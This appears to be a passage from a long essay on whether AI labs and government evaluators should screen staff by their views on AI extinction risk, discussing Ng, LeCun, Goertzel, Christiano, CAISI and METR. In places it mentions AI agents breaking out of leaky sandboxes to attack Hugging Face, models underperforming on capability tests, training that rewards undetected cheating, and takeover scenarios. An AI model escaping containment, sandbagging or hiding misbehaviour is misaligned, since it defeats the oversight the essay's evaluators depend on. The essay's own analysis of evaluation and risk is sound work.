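In 2015 Ng told Splinter, in *The case against killer robots*, that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said the problem might arise in hundreds or thousands of years, and he had no idea how to work on it productively now. As evidence, he cited machine translation systems, which had processed practically every text that existed in both English and Chinese but still translated much worse than people who had read a tiny fraction of that text. He concluded that people must learn in a very different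 way and that human-level AI would need new ideas. He gave the same timescale two years later (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017).

Most of this is now out of date. Language models routinely translate well between English and Chinese. Safety research is an ordinary job, with models to test and incidents to investigate, so it is no longer true that there is nothing to work on. Ng's point about learning has held up better, because models still need far more examples than people do. LeCun makes much the same point with his example of teenage drivers. But a model that learns inefficiently can still become very capable if its makers can afford enough data and computing power, so the point is less reassuring than it was in 2015.

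Ng later gave different reasons. A week after the 2023 statement, Ng (2023) wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he struggled to see how AI could cause extinction, but that he had an "ethical responsibility" to keep an open mind, partly because he respected Hinton and Bengio. He then asked worried people what they had in mind. According to his article in The Batch, *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, they mentioned a criminal using AI to make a bioweapon, and an AI wiping people out without noticing, as people have wiped out other species. He found these scenarios vague and thought they amounted to "it could happen". He said he could not prove it wouldn't, any more than he could prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens here to kill everyone.

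So Ng did what Krueger complained most of their colleagues had not done. He may be wrong, but it would be hard to call him ignorant or incurious, and an employer would need another reason to think him unfit.

That December Ng told a US Senate forum that the odds of AI causing human extinction were about one in 10 million over a century (Constantin 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). Hinton's estimate of 10 per cent is a million times higher and covers only a decade. Ng's figure is also awkward for anyone who argues that the question is open, because it amounts to a claim that the question is very nearly closed. Someone who is really unsure might say 1 per cent or decline to give a number.

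The best reply to the argument from uncertainty is that if nobody knows how dangerous AI is, the people who build it have reason to give the danger some attention, which is more than a dismisser will grant. Hinton made roughly this reply in October 2026 to Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who had complained that a 10 per cent estimate does not become scientific just because a scientist makes it. Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026) reports Hinton's response that nobody can accurately calculate the risk of a technology that has never existed. Huang is right that the 10 per cent is a judgement and not a measurement, but his own view that there is virtually no chance of extinction by 2030 is also a judgement.

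Ng gave a better argument in New Delhi in October 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026), he called the attack on Hugging Face a set of "engineering problems to be solved" and compared AI to aviation. Nobody controls aeroplanes perfectly, but engineers made flying safe by repeatedly finding and fixing faults. He also credited OpenAI with taking the security of its agents much more seriously after the attack.

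Aviation became safe because people were still around to investigate each crash. AI fits the comparison so far, since people noticed the attack and OpenAI tightened its controls. Even Hinton expects people to survive the next failures. He likened the attack to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and predicted something closer to Chernobyl by the end of 2027, such as a huge blackout or a week without a working financial system. He thought people could recover from it and that it might make them pay attention. Ng and Hinton therefore disagree mainly about whether every serious accident will leave someone to learn from it, and less about the next one. People also can't fix faults that stay hidden, and Bengio suspects that current methods may be making this problem worse by rewarding AIs that cheat without getting caught.

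### LeCun's reasons, then and now

LeCun's best-known argument compares AI with cats. In October 2024, according to *Un pionier al Inteligenței Artificiale spune că AI rivalizează cu animalele*, he said that a cat has a mental model of the physical world, a lasting memory, and some ability to reason and plan, and that the most advanced AI had none of these. He thought researchers should have the beginnings of a design for something smarter than a house cat before they worried urgently about controlling something smarter than themselves.

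Two years later, the claim that AI systems cannot reason or plan at all is no longer credible. The agents that attacked Hugging Face carried out a long, multi-step operation, and mathematicians now use models to look for proofs. Other sceptical forecasts from that period also look wrong now. In November 2023, TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* gave a new paper as a reason to think the fear of doom overblown. The paper suggested that language models could do little beyond their training. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said then that if this was right, "the gravy train will run out soon", but it has not run out in the three years since.

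Only the part of the argument about cats that concerns the physical world survives. LeCun still holds that language models have no real understanding of that world and that making them bigger will never produce human-level intelligence. He said so in January 2026 at Davos, where Hassabis also described current systems as "nowhere near" AGI, according to Fortune (2026). Hassabis still backed Amodei's call for a slower pace eight months later.

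*Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* sets out two more of LeCun's reasons. He thinks the wish to dominate comes from human evolution, not intelligence, so an intelligent machine would not have it unless somebody put it there. He also expects future systems to pursue precise objectives within built-in guardrails. Events have not refuted either claim. But the first does not address the anthill problem, and Hinton raises a version of that problem when he warns that an AI could work out subgoals that give it a reason to get rid of people. The second is a proposal for a safe design, and its safety depends on how well the guardrails work.

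LeCun attributes the summer's incidents to bad design. He told Forlini that the agents were doing exactly what people had asked of them, and that the sandboxes, the sealed-off environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He called such incidents "totally preventable". In the same week, an OpenAI safety researcher complained that AI laboratories understand cybersecurity poorly, and listed this among the main reasons AI might do great harm. The two agree about the fault but draw opposite conclusions from it. LeCun's diagnosis may well be right, but OpenAI did not prevent the attack, so his diagnosis is reassuring only if the people building the next sandbox are better at containing agents.

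LeCun now runs AMI Labs, a company that works on world models, systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves. If he is right that language models lack this ability, then, oddly, his own project is more likely to lead to AGI than the models he tells people not to fear. Russell's question about what happens if it works therefore applies fully to LeCun. His answer is the guardrails, which an interviewer could reasonably question him about at length.

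Both LeCun and Ng also accuse people who worry about extinction of having ulterior motives. LeCun fears large companies shaping the rules to keep out competitors more than he fears extinction (De Agostini, 2026, *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*). In November he called Amodei's warnings about openly released models "a new form of medieval obscurantism" (Faisal, 2026, *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*). Ng described the warnings of September 2026, which began when the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused his employers of gambling with people's lives, as a wave of publicity. Constantin's outlet looked into the posts that followed and found people imitating one another, with no sign of a coordinated campaign. Some companies may still profit from fear. That would be a good reason to read their proposals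 for regulation carefully, but it has no bearing on whether a model could escape its makers' control.

### A builder of AGI who is not convinced

Ng and LeCun don't expect today's methods to produce AGI soon, but Ben Goertzel expects other methods to. He met Yudkowsky in the late 1990s and has heard him argue the case for doom in person for a quarter of a century. In 2000 Yudkowsky visited Goertzel's company, Webmind, to persuade its staff to stop trying to build AGI, or at least to think hard about safety. On the same visit he showed Goertzel a programming language he was designing to build AGI himself. Goertzel later headed research for a time at Yudkowsky's institute, and left on friendly terms without having changed his mind.

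Goertzel, in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, answers the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He grants that nobody can be certain AGI won't kill everyone, but rejects the step from "we can't rule it out" to "it will almost certainly happen". One argument for that step is that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about people. Goertzel agrees, but says developers won't pick one at random, because they will start from systems shaped by human culture and meant to serve at least some humans. He also thinks that intelligence and kindness tend to go together, since mammals are both cleverer and kinder than reptiles, and people can sympathise with more kinds of creature than other mammals can.

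The comparison with mammals is the weakest part of Goertzel's argument. Mammals evolved to look after their young, which may explain their warmth regardless of intelligence. Goertzel adds that training already shapes how language models behave, which he takes as a hint that they can learn values. Bengio would reply that training may only teach a model to look well behaved. One of Goertzel's readers pointed out that the book's claim is narrower than he makes it sound, because it covers only superintelligence built with anything like current techniques. Goertzel's team is deliberately using a different design, so he could accept much of the book and carry on with his work.

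Goertzel expects AGI by about 2029. He designs his system with moral agency in mind, organises conferences on beneficial AGI, and calls it "genuinely dangerous" to go ahead without considering such things. Since he does not dismiss the risk, a laboratory that rejected people for dismissing it should accept him, but one that required a high p(doom) would turn him away. He has a stake in the answer because he has spent his career trying to build AGI.

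### Work that has no bearing on AGI

Most AI work won't lead to AGI, as Russell accepts in his version of the case for the bar. In his 2023 letter, Ng cites Christopher Manning of Stanford, who said that a large, quiet majority in the field build useful software and don't share the worry about existential risk. Even Newport, who is very hostile to the frontier laboratories in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, insists that AI progress in general is not the problem.

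A broad test might also put off people nobody meant to exclude. Ng reports that some high-school students taking AI courses were apprehensive about AI because they had heard it might lead to extinction and wanted no part in that. His evidence is thin, because he gives no numbers and the courses came from a company in which his own fund had invested. But the worry is plausible, since a 16-year-old cannot easily tell a frontier laboratory from a hospital software firm.

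Defenders of the bar can concede nearly all of this and apply it only at frontier laboratories. They still face the problem that techniques developed for one purpose get used for others. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper about machine translation. It would have been unreasonable to ask the eight researchers for their views on extinction before letting them work on translation. The danger came later, when companies used the design to train enormous models. A company can examine the views of the people who decide to train such models without questioning everyone whose ideas it uses.

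### What a field gains from dissent

John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of unpopular opinions in *On Liberty* (1859). A silenced opinion may be true, and anyone who silences it is assuming that they cannot be mistaken. It may be false overall but contain some truth that the accepted view leaves out. And if it is entirely false, people who never have to answer it will forget why they believe the truth. Mill added that people have to hear objections from someone who believes them and argues for them in earnest, not just from their own teachers.

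LeCun illustrates the middle case. Even if he is quite wrong about extinction, his complaint about leaky sandboxes is useful, and colleagues thinking only about a machine's hidden motives might have missed it. The argument applies equally to people who worry about extinction, since they were the dissenters in 2008.

Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, modeled a related idea mathematically in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). He imagined a community of scientists with two methods for solving a problem. Each method's chance of success rises with the number of people using it, but each additional person adds less. If everyone chooses the method that looks better, too many people end up using it.

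Suppose ten researchers have a 60 per cent chance of success if they all use the better method. If eight use it and two use a worse one, the better method has a 55 per cent chance of success and the worse one has a 20 per cent chance. If the methods succeed or fail independently, both fail with probability 0.45 × 0.80, or 36 per cent. The divided group therefore succeeds 64 per cent of the time, even if everyone in it agrees which method is better. Kitcher noticed that vanity can help, because a scientist who wants the credit may choose the neglected method, where fewer people are competing for it.

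This is a good argument for having somebody work on world models while nearly everyone else works on language models. It is a weaker argument for having researchers who dismiss existential risk, because Kitcher's community needs people to work on different methods, and a researcher can do that whatever they believe about extinction. In his model, a failed method also wastes nothing but effort. If one of the two methods had even a small chance of killing people outside the community, those four percentage points might not be worth the risk.

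Mill made a distinction that helps those who defend a bar. He thought anyone should be free to print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the authorities could justly punish someone who shouted it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. His argument supports a sceptic's right to publish, lecture and be answered, but it doesn't give anyone the right to decide when a dangerous model is ready. A laboratory that took Mill seriously would want convinced sceptics in its debates, but could still be selective about who approves a release.

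### Professing the right opinion

The last objection is that people can lie about their views to pass the test. In Mill's day, courts refused to hear witnesses who would not profess a belief in God, on the theory that atheists could not be trusted. Mill pointed out that the rule let in every atheist willing to lie and kept out only the honest ones.

A belief test for AI would sort people in the same way. Suppose 100 people apply to a laboratory, 40 of them dismiss the risk, and 10 of those 40 would lie about it. The test removes the 30 who answer honestly. The laboratory then chooses from the remaining 70, including the 10 who lied, and can no longer tell who they are.

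Such a test would also make warnings from AI companies' staff less useful to outsiders. Bengio argued after Coxon's resignation that society needs to hear from scientists in the laboratories, because they often see a danger months before a model reaches the public. But their warnings are valuable only if they could have said something else. If a company were known to hire only worried people, a sceptic could fairly reply that its staff were worried because the company had selected for worry.

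People who pretend to hold a view can also come to believe it. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, Ng describes people who make a mild statement about the dangers of AI, get attention or praise, and become more alarmist, partly because they feel they have to stay consistent with their earlier statements. He was explaining alarm, but a company that rewarded reassurance could make people complacent in the same way. In either case, the opinion would reflect what the employer wanted to hear.

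Supporters of a test can fairly reply to the arithmetic that dismissers make up 40 per cent of the applicants but only one in seven of those who pass, so the test achieves most of what they wanted. Employers also ask about teamwork, even though applicants feign enthusiasm for it. The reply is weakest for the jobs where the test matters most. Someone who lies about the risk to get a job in safety evaluation may be a worse hire than an open sceptic, whose colleagues at least know to check the work. For those jobs, employers would do better to set a task that is hard to fake, such as finding the flaw in a safety report.

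## The view that fear of the risk is itself disqualifying

Some critics would keep worried people out of safety evaluation in particular. They argue that someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe cannot be trusted to measure how dangerous a model is. This argument has come up in disputes over who runs the US government's AI testing.

### The case against a worried evaluator

Critics first object that the belief is speculative. For an AI to take over, someone has to build a superintelligence, and it has to have its own aims, escape control, and be able to overpower everyone who resists. If each of these four steps has an even chance of following from the one before, the probability of all four is about 6 per cent, and every number in that calculation is a guess. Human extinction has never happened, so there are no past cases to base an estimate on. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has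 spent decades scoring forecasts, found that they become less accurate the further ahead people try to predict. These critics conclude that an institute that relies on careful measurement should not put someone known for such a guess in charge of its tests.

This complaint describes the numbers fairly, but it gives less reason for reassurance than it seems to. There may be several routes to catastrophe, and their probabilities would add up. A 6 per cent chance of losing control of the world would also be alarming.

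Critics also object that the worry comes from effective altruism, a loosely organised philanthropic movement with aims of its own. Its members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* traces the movement's roots to Peter Singer's 1972 argument that if you ought to ruin your clothes to save a drowning child, you ought to make larger sacrifices to save lives in distant countries. Its main causes today are global poverty, farmed animals and global catastrophes, including those that AI might cause. Many members accept longtermism, the view that the long-term future of humanity should have priority. An evaluator from this movement may owe jobs, grants and friendships to people who think AI is dangerous, and may find it uncomfortable to report that a model is safe.

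A third complaint is that staff who spend their time on imagined takeovers neglect problems that hurt people now, such as bias in hiring software, misinformation and ordinary cybersecurity failures. This matters more at a small agency than at a large one. The American testing centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

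The most serious complaint is that fear could distort the measurements. Suppose a model fails a test of whether it can help someone make a bioweapon. The failure may reflect a lack of knowledge or deliberate underperformance. An evaluator who expects deception may keep testing until something alarming turns up, while one who expects none may stop after the first failure. Both could report their results honestly and still mislead readers. A chemist with a strong hunch can compare the result with a known standard, but evaluators have no such standard for a model that is secretly planning to escape.

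### Psychological explanations of the worry

If the belief is mistaken, its critics need to explain why so many able people hold it. One possible explanation is Ng's, that praise for mild warnings leads people to make stronger ones. Another is that people dislike change and uncertainty, and they felt a similar dread about nuclear power and genetic engineering. The neuroscientist Tali Sharot has found that people tend to be optimistic about their own lives but pessimistic about their country's future, so fear of AI might come from a general pessimism about society. Intelligent people are also good at arguing for conclusions they already feel to be true.

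These explanations fit the general public better than experts such as Hinton and Bengio. Wishful thinking would have led them to conclude that their life's work was safe, and fear of novelty doesn't easily explain the views of people who had worked on the technology for decades. Selection is a more plausible explanation for the views of professional evaluators, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to apply for jobs testing it.

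Explanations of this sort also work for people who are not worried about the risk. Krueger traced his colleagues' lack of concern to the disappointments of earlier decades, and a sceptic with a large salary from an AI company has an obvious reason to think the work harmless. Knowing why someone came to believe something is a reason to check their evidence, but it does not show whether they are right.

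### Paul Christiano and the standards institute

In March 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, was setting up an AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department, which oversees NIST, was expected to appoint Paul Christiano to a senior post there. VentureBeat, citing at least two anonymous sources, reported that month that NIST staff members and scientists had threatened to resign over the appointment. They feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism could compromise the institute's objectivity. One source said that managers had rushed him through the hiring process without telling people, and the choice reportedly came directly from Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary.

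VentureBeat said its sources had direct knowledge of the situation, but didn't say that they worked at NIST. It didn't say how many people had threatened to leave or name any of them. Readers soon noticed that the report was consistent with one or two unhappy employees. It was equally consistent with a larger group, since staff who fear for their jobs have good reason to stay anonymous. The report is therefore reasonable evidence that somebody at NIST objected, but poor evidence of a general revolt. It also came out before Christiano had started, so his critics were predicting bias rather than responding to his work at the institute.

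Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, the only expert named in the report, called Christiano "extremely qualified" for some of the work that President Joe Biden had ordered, which included testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. But he understood why NIST's scientists, who were used to methodical, well-grounded measurement, were apprehensive about having to evaluate hypothetical risks from general-purpose models. He hoped that Raimondo would reconsider the appointment if it drove out star scientists.

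Raimondo appointed Christiano head of AI safety that April. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* describes his duties and record. He was to design and run tests of frontier models, focusing on abilities that might threaten national security, and to advise on reducing the risks. He had a doctorate in computer science from Berkeley and had led OpenAI's language model alignment team. There he pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers use people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to give higher-rated ones. He had also founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and started the frontier model testing project that became METR.

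The objection that VentureBeat reported was about his associates and beliefs, not his expertise. He was an expert on AI models rather than pathogens or nuclear material, so one could reasonably doubt whether he was "extremely qualified" for every part of the job. That would have been an ordinary objection to an appointment, and colleagues with the right training could have filled the gap.

### What "50/50" meant

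People who opposed Christiano's appointment emphasized his estimate of the risk. *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, a hostile opinion piece in the Daily Beast that March, said he predicted a "50/50" chance that AI would wipe out humanity. SiliconANGLE (2024) more cautiously said that people had called him a former AI doomer, and quoted a podcast in which he gave a 50/50 chance of "doom". But Christiano did not use "doom" to mean extinction. According to Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, he told the Bankless podcast in 2023 that there was perhaps a 10 to 20 per cent chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people died.

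Christiano published a fuller set of estimates that year, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* presents as diagrams. They concern the ten years after people build AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, whenever that happens. He gave a 46 per cent probability that humanity would by then have irreversibly messed up its future. It has three parts:

- a 22 per cent chance of an AI takeover, made up of 15 per cent for systems that people build and 7 per cent for later systems that those systems build;
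- a 9 per cent chance that most people die for some other reason connected with AI, such as a more destructive war;
- a 15 per cent chance of ruining the future in some other way, such as creating a permanent dystopia.

He thought most people would die in only about half of takeovers, which gave a probability of 11 per cent. Adding 9 per cent for other causes brought his probability that most humans would die to 20 per cent, less than half the figure his critics quoted. By "most" he meant more than half, so even the 20 per cent is not quite a probability of extinction.

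Christiano did not claim much precision, writing that he might say 50 per cent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after. Only his estimate of a 15 per cent chance of a takeover by systems that people build had much to do with his daily work, and he advised readers not to defer even to that. He also said he had little sympathy for people who were confident either that the problem was real and hard to fix or that it wasn't. Even if 46 per cent is far too high, this is not the attitude of someone who has settled the answer in advance.

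### Collin Burns and his former employer

The Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct it, but he was out within days. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported on 23 April that the department had picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still onboarding. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

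According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The company was then in a bitter dispute with the administration. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had declared it a risk to the national security supply chain. NDTV says Burns left less than a week after taking office, but Mitchell says he was replaced during onboarding.

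If the Post was right, the administration removed Burns because of where he had worked, not because of what he believed about extinction. That criterion would rule out someone who left Anthropic because they found their colleagues' fears absurd, but not a professor who feared extinction and had never worked for a company. Christiano's case supports this reading, because he kept his post at the agency under the same administration until 2026, although his estimates had been public for years.

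Past employment can be a fair concern. A director who still held shares in a company would gain from a favourable report on its models, and one who had left on bad terms might want to hurt it. Rules requiring directors to sell shares and step aside from particular reviews deal with both problems. Nothing in the reports suggests that Burns refused such terms. They describe the objection as political, so his removal is poor evidence that frightened people measure badly.

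His successor, Fall, also served only briefly, resigning in July. NDTV reports that the administration gave no reason. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head, and the Commerce Department expected to name a permanent one within weeks, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). It still had not named one by 8 November, when the Associated Press reported that the centre had also stopped publishing its research. By then the centre had been renamed again, with "Super Intelligence" in its title. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that officials might alter or tone down findings to please the AI industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

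### "Doomer" as a political label

Trump's allies had been attacking people worried about AI risk as a group since at least the previous autumn. In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the president's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". According to Fortune (2025), he described it as a billion-dollar plot financed by rich effective altruists. He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had catalogued hundreds of groups calling for strict regulation or a moratorium. She argued that much of their money came from a small circle of donors, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

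The funding deserves scrutiny, just as it would if a few oil companies paid for most research on air pollution. If many organisations share a donor, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. But a list of donors cannot show that the public's distrust is artificial, since people may have their own reasons for disliking a technology that its makers call dangerous.

The attacks intensified in September 2026 after Amodei called for a slower pace. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that senior figures in the administration had targeted effective altruism that week. Two days later, Gold (2026) described in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* an official meme campaign that portrayed effective altruists as the enemy. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" over a picture of Trump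 saluting. Singer recalls in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that he first took the post for satire.

*Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) describes a later memo about Amodei, which the reporters obtained while it was circulating in the White House. Its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work there. He wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "shrimp over families". He named Amodei among the people who had built the movement's network, and also listed abortion, veganism and civil rights for digital minds, without tying these directly to Amodei. One senior official told the reporters that Amodei was "a little too weird" for Trump.

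Amodei has ties to the movement. He once shared a home with Holden Karnofsky, who helped found the charity evaluator GiveWell, later married Amodei's sister Daniela and now works at Anthropic. Amodei denies being a member, and Daniela Amodei, the company's president, has said that she does not identify with the term. Amodei had complained of "doomerism" that January, eight months before Trump's allies made him its public face. By then the word had come to stand for a set of people and for opinions about animals and foreigners that have no bearing on whether a model is safe, and it had little to do with anyone's p(doom).

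The people using the label also want different things. Many of the 2024 critics thought worry about extinction was drawing attention away from bias and misinformation, and wanted more action on both. Trump's allies mostly want companies to build faster under fewer rules. When the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute, its secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. Effective altruism has Democratic critics too. One Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were crazy and dangerous.

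In reply, Singer cited GiveWell's estimate that donations to the charities it recommends will save more than 340,000 lives, and noted that Turing had warned about thinking machines long before effective altruism existed. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, conceded in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that effective altruism's ideas were strange enough for people to misunderstand and that members could explain them better. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that other critics of the campaign called it a distraction from growing public concern about AI.

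### Friends, customers and auditors

The campaign soon extended to the organisations that check AI companies' work. Sacks said in September that METR was too close to Anthropic to count as independent. He later argued that professional auditors, rather than non-governmental organisations, should oversee AI, according to a Washington Post report summarised by 董. In early October Trump added Sacks and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, to his new Super Intelligence Force. Michael had compared warnings of extreme danger to the philosophy of a death cult. Brad Carson, whose nonprofit campaigns for AI regulation, accused Trump's allies of trying to smear anyone who wanted meaningful rules.

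Gyges (2026) makes Sacks's point about METR without mentioning cults. His paper asks *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and answers no. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts laboratory staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have to step aside, and Gyges thinks METR might fail the same standard. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time.

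These are good objections, and none of them depends on METR's staff being afraid of AI. Close friendships could even make evaluators too lenient, the opposite of what critics of doomers predict. Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic asks for expertise and independence, and it defines independence by shareholdings and financial or operational dependence, not by opinions.

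Professional auditors have a different problem, since a firm that depends on a client's fees has a reason to avoid upsetting the client. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, and that Anthropic admitted pooled or government funding would be better. METR takes no money from the laboratories, so on this point it is more independent than the auditors Sacks prefers.

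Evaluators also need the company's staff to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three employees that autumn for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this. If the two men are right, a company can weaken an evaluation by frightening its own staff, whether the evaluators are calm or anxious.

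### Hinton and Bengio under the same rule

A rule against anyone who takes extinction seriously would exclude Hinton and Bengio from evaluation. At the frontier laboratories whose heads signed the 2023 statement, it would also require the people inspecting the models to be less worried about extinction than the laboratories' own heads.

A rule against effective altruists would give a different result, because the movement's donors and social life do little to explain why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds. The objection to Christiano applies to them only if it was about his beliefs rather than his associates, and in that case the critic has to explain why two of the field's most distinguished scientists are unfit to test its products.

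The critic's best answer is that excellent scientists who fear the risk may still be the wrong people to measure it, just as even a learned judge should step aside after publicly predicting the verdict. On this view, Hinton could advise an institute, give evidence to it and criticise its reports, but should not run its tests.

The comparison works against someone who has already declared a particular model dangerous, but less well against someone with a general view about the future of AI, because judges have general views about crime and still try criminal cases. Christiano's 46 per cent was a guess about civilisation in the decade after human labour becomes obsolete. It implies very little about whether a model released in 2024 could help someone make a nerve agent, and he could have reported that the model couldn't without changing his estimate.

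### Strong expectations in both directions

Simple arithmetic shows when a prior expectation distorts a judgement. Suppose a test gives a suspicious result that is four times as likely when a model is hiding its abilities as when it is not. An evaluator who began 50 per cent sure that the model was hiding its abilities should now be 80 per cent sure. One who began at 20 per cent should now be at 50 per cent, and one who began at 1 per cent should be at about 4 per cent.

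The same thing happens in reverse. An evaluator who began 99 per cent sure that a model was deceptive would still be about 96 per cent sure after a result four times as likely from an honest model as from a deceptive one. Strong expectations are therefore equally hard to shift in either direction, and evaluators near the middle are the easiest to persuade. By this measure Christiano's estimates are moderate, and the worry is about people who are nearly certain of doom or who, like Ng in 2023, put the chance of extinction at one in 10 million. Someone who thought it that unlikely that a particular model was deceptive would need evidence about 10 million times as likely from a deceptive model as from an honest one to reach even odds. Ng's figure was about humanity over a century, though, so he might well be open-minded about any given model.

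One evaluator's mistakes can do more harm than another's, even if both are equally stubborn. A false alarm may delay a useful product for months, while a missed danger could kill people. Some would therefore prefer a slightly anxious evaluator, as one might prefer a slightly anxious lift inspector. Kaushik's description of NIST suggests the reply that a measurement institute should report what it found and how uncertain it is, and leave elected officials to decide how much caution to apply. If evaluators build caution into their figures without saying so and officials then add their own, nobody can tell how dangerous the model looked to begin with.

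Sacks's complaint is stronger if it is about a whole profession drawn from one circle. Suppose three evaluators each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly calling a safe model dangerous. If their mistakes are independent, all three will do so only once in 1,000 cases. If they all make the same mistaken assumption, all three could do so once in ten cases, and their agreement will look far more convincing than it should. The same arithmetic applies to three sceptics who overlook the same danger. This is a reason to include some evaluators who doubt the risk, but not to remove everyone who fears it.

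Evaluators can also choose their tests and decide what counts as failure before they see any results, and publish their methods so that people with other expectations, such as a sceptic who distrusts Christiano, can repeat the work. Outsiders can no longer check the government's results this way, because its testing centre has stopped releasing them.

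## The view that those who fear the risk should not build AI

Christiano's critics wanted to keep him out of a government job because they thought fear would make him bad at it. Other people want frightened researchers to leave AI companies, however good they are at their jobs, because they believe anyone who thinks their work may help kill everyone should stop doing it. If they are right, a brilliant engineer has more reason to stop than a mediocre one, because the brilliant engineer does more to hasten the danger.

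### A duty that falls on the worried

The claim draws on most people's moral belief that it is wrong to expose strangers to a serious risk of death without asking them, and nobody has asked the world's population about superintelligence. If an engineer thought a dam had a one in ten chance of collapsing on the town below, few people would accept cheap electricity as a reason to build it. *Do you work at an AI lab?*, a post addressed to employees of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and other companies, tells them, "You are a free person, and you can quit today."

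Oddly, the duty applies only to people who believe in the danger. Suppose two engineers train the same model, and one fears extinction while the other finds the idea silly. Only the first has to resign, although their work affects everyone else in the same way. People who make the moral claim can answer that the second engineer is negligent, since the heads of the frontier laboratories have publicly acknowledged the risk and an employee has little excuse for never looking into it. But that answer doesn't cover someone who, like Ng, has looked into the risk and is unconvinced.

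In an online argument about whether such employees are evil, a capabilities researcher at Anthropic defended the job. The researcher believed that it reduced existential risk on balance, but saw about a 25 per cent chance that it was a terrible mistake and immensely harmful to the world. By a simple expected-value calculation, those odds justify the job only if the harm in the bad case is less than three times the benefit in the good case. Someone who makes the moral claim would object to the calculation itself, because the people put at risk have not agreed to it, whereas a surgeon needs the patient's agreement to perform an operation with a 25 per cent chance of death.

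### The person who takes the job next

The usual reply is that resigning achieves little because somebody else will take the job. A reader of *Do you work at an AI lab?*, who thought AI would more likely than not kill everyone, expected the replacement to be almost as good at the technical work but to "care far less than you do about AI existential risk". The reader wanted worried people to stay so that they would be there when many employees tried to persuade their bosses to pause.

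The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar case in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job researching them. He needs the money, and if he refuses, the laboratory will hire someone who will pursue the research with more zeal. He should take the job if it is judged by results. Williams thought this reasoning left out George's integrity, because each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than what other people do. Many readers sympathise with George if he refuses. But if a more careful employee really did lower the chance of extinction, someone who refused a job at an AI company to protect their integrity would leave everyone else at greater risk.

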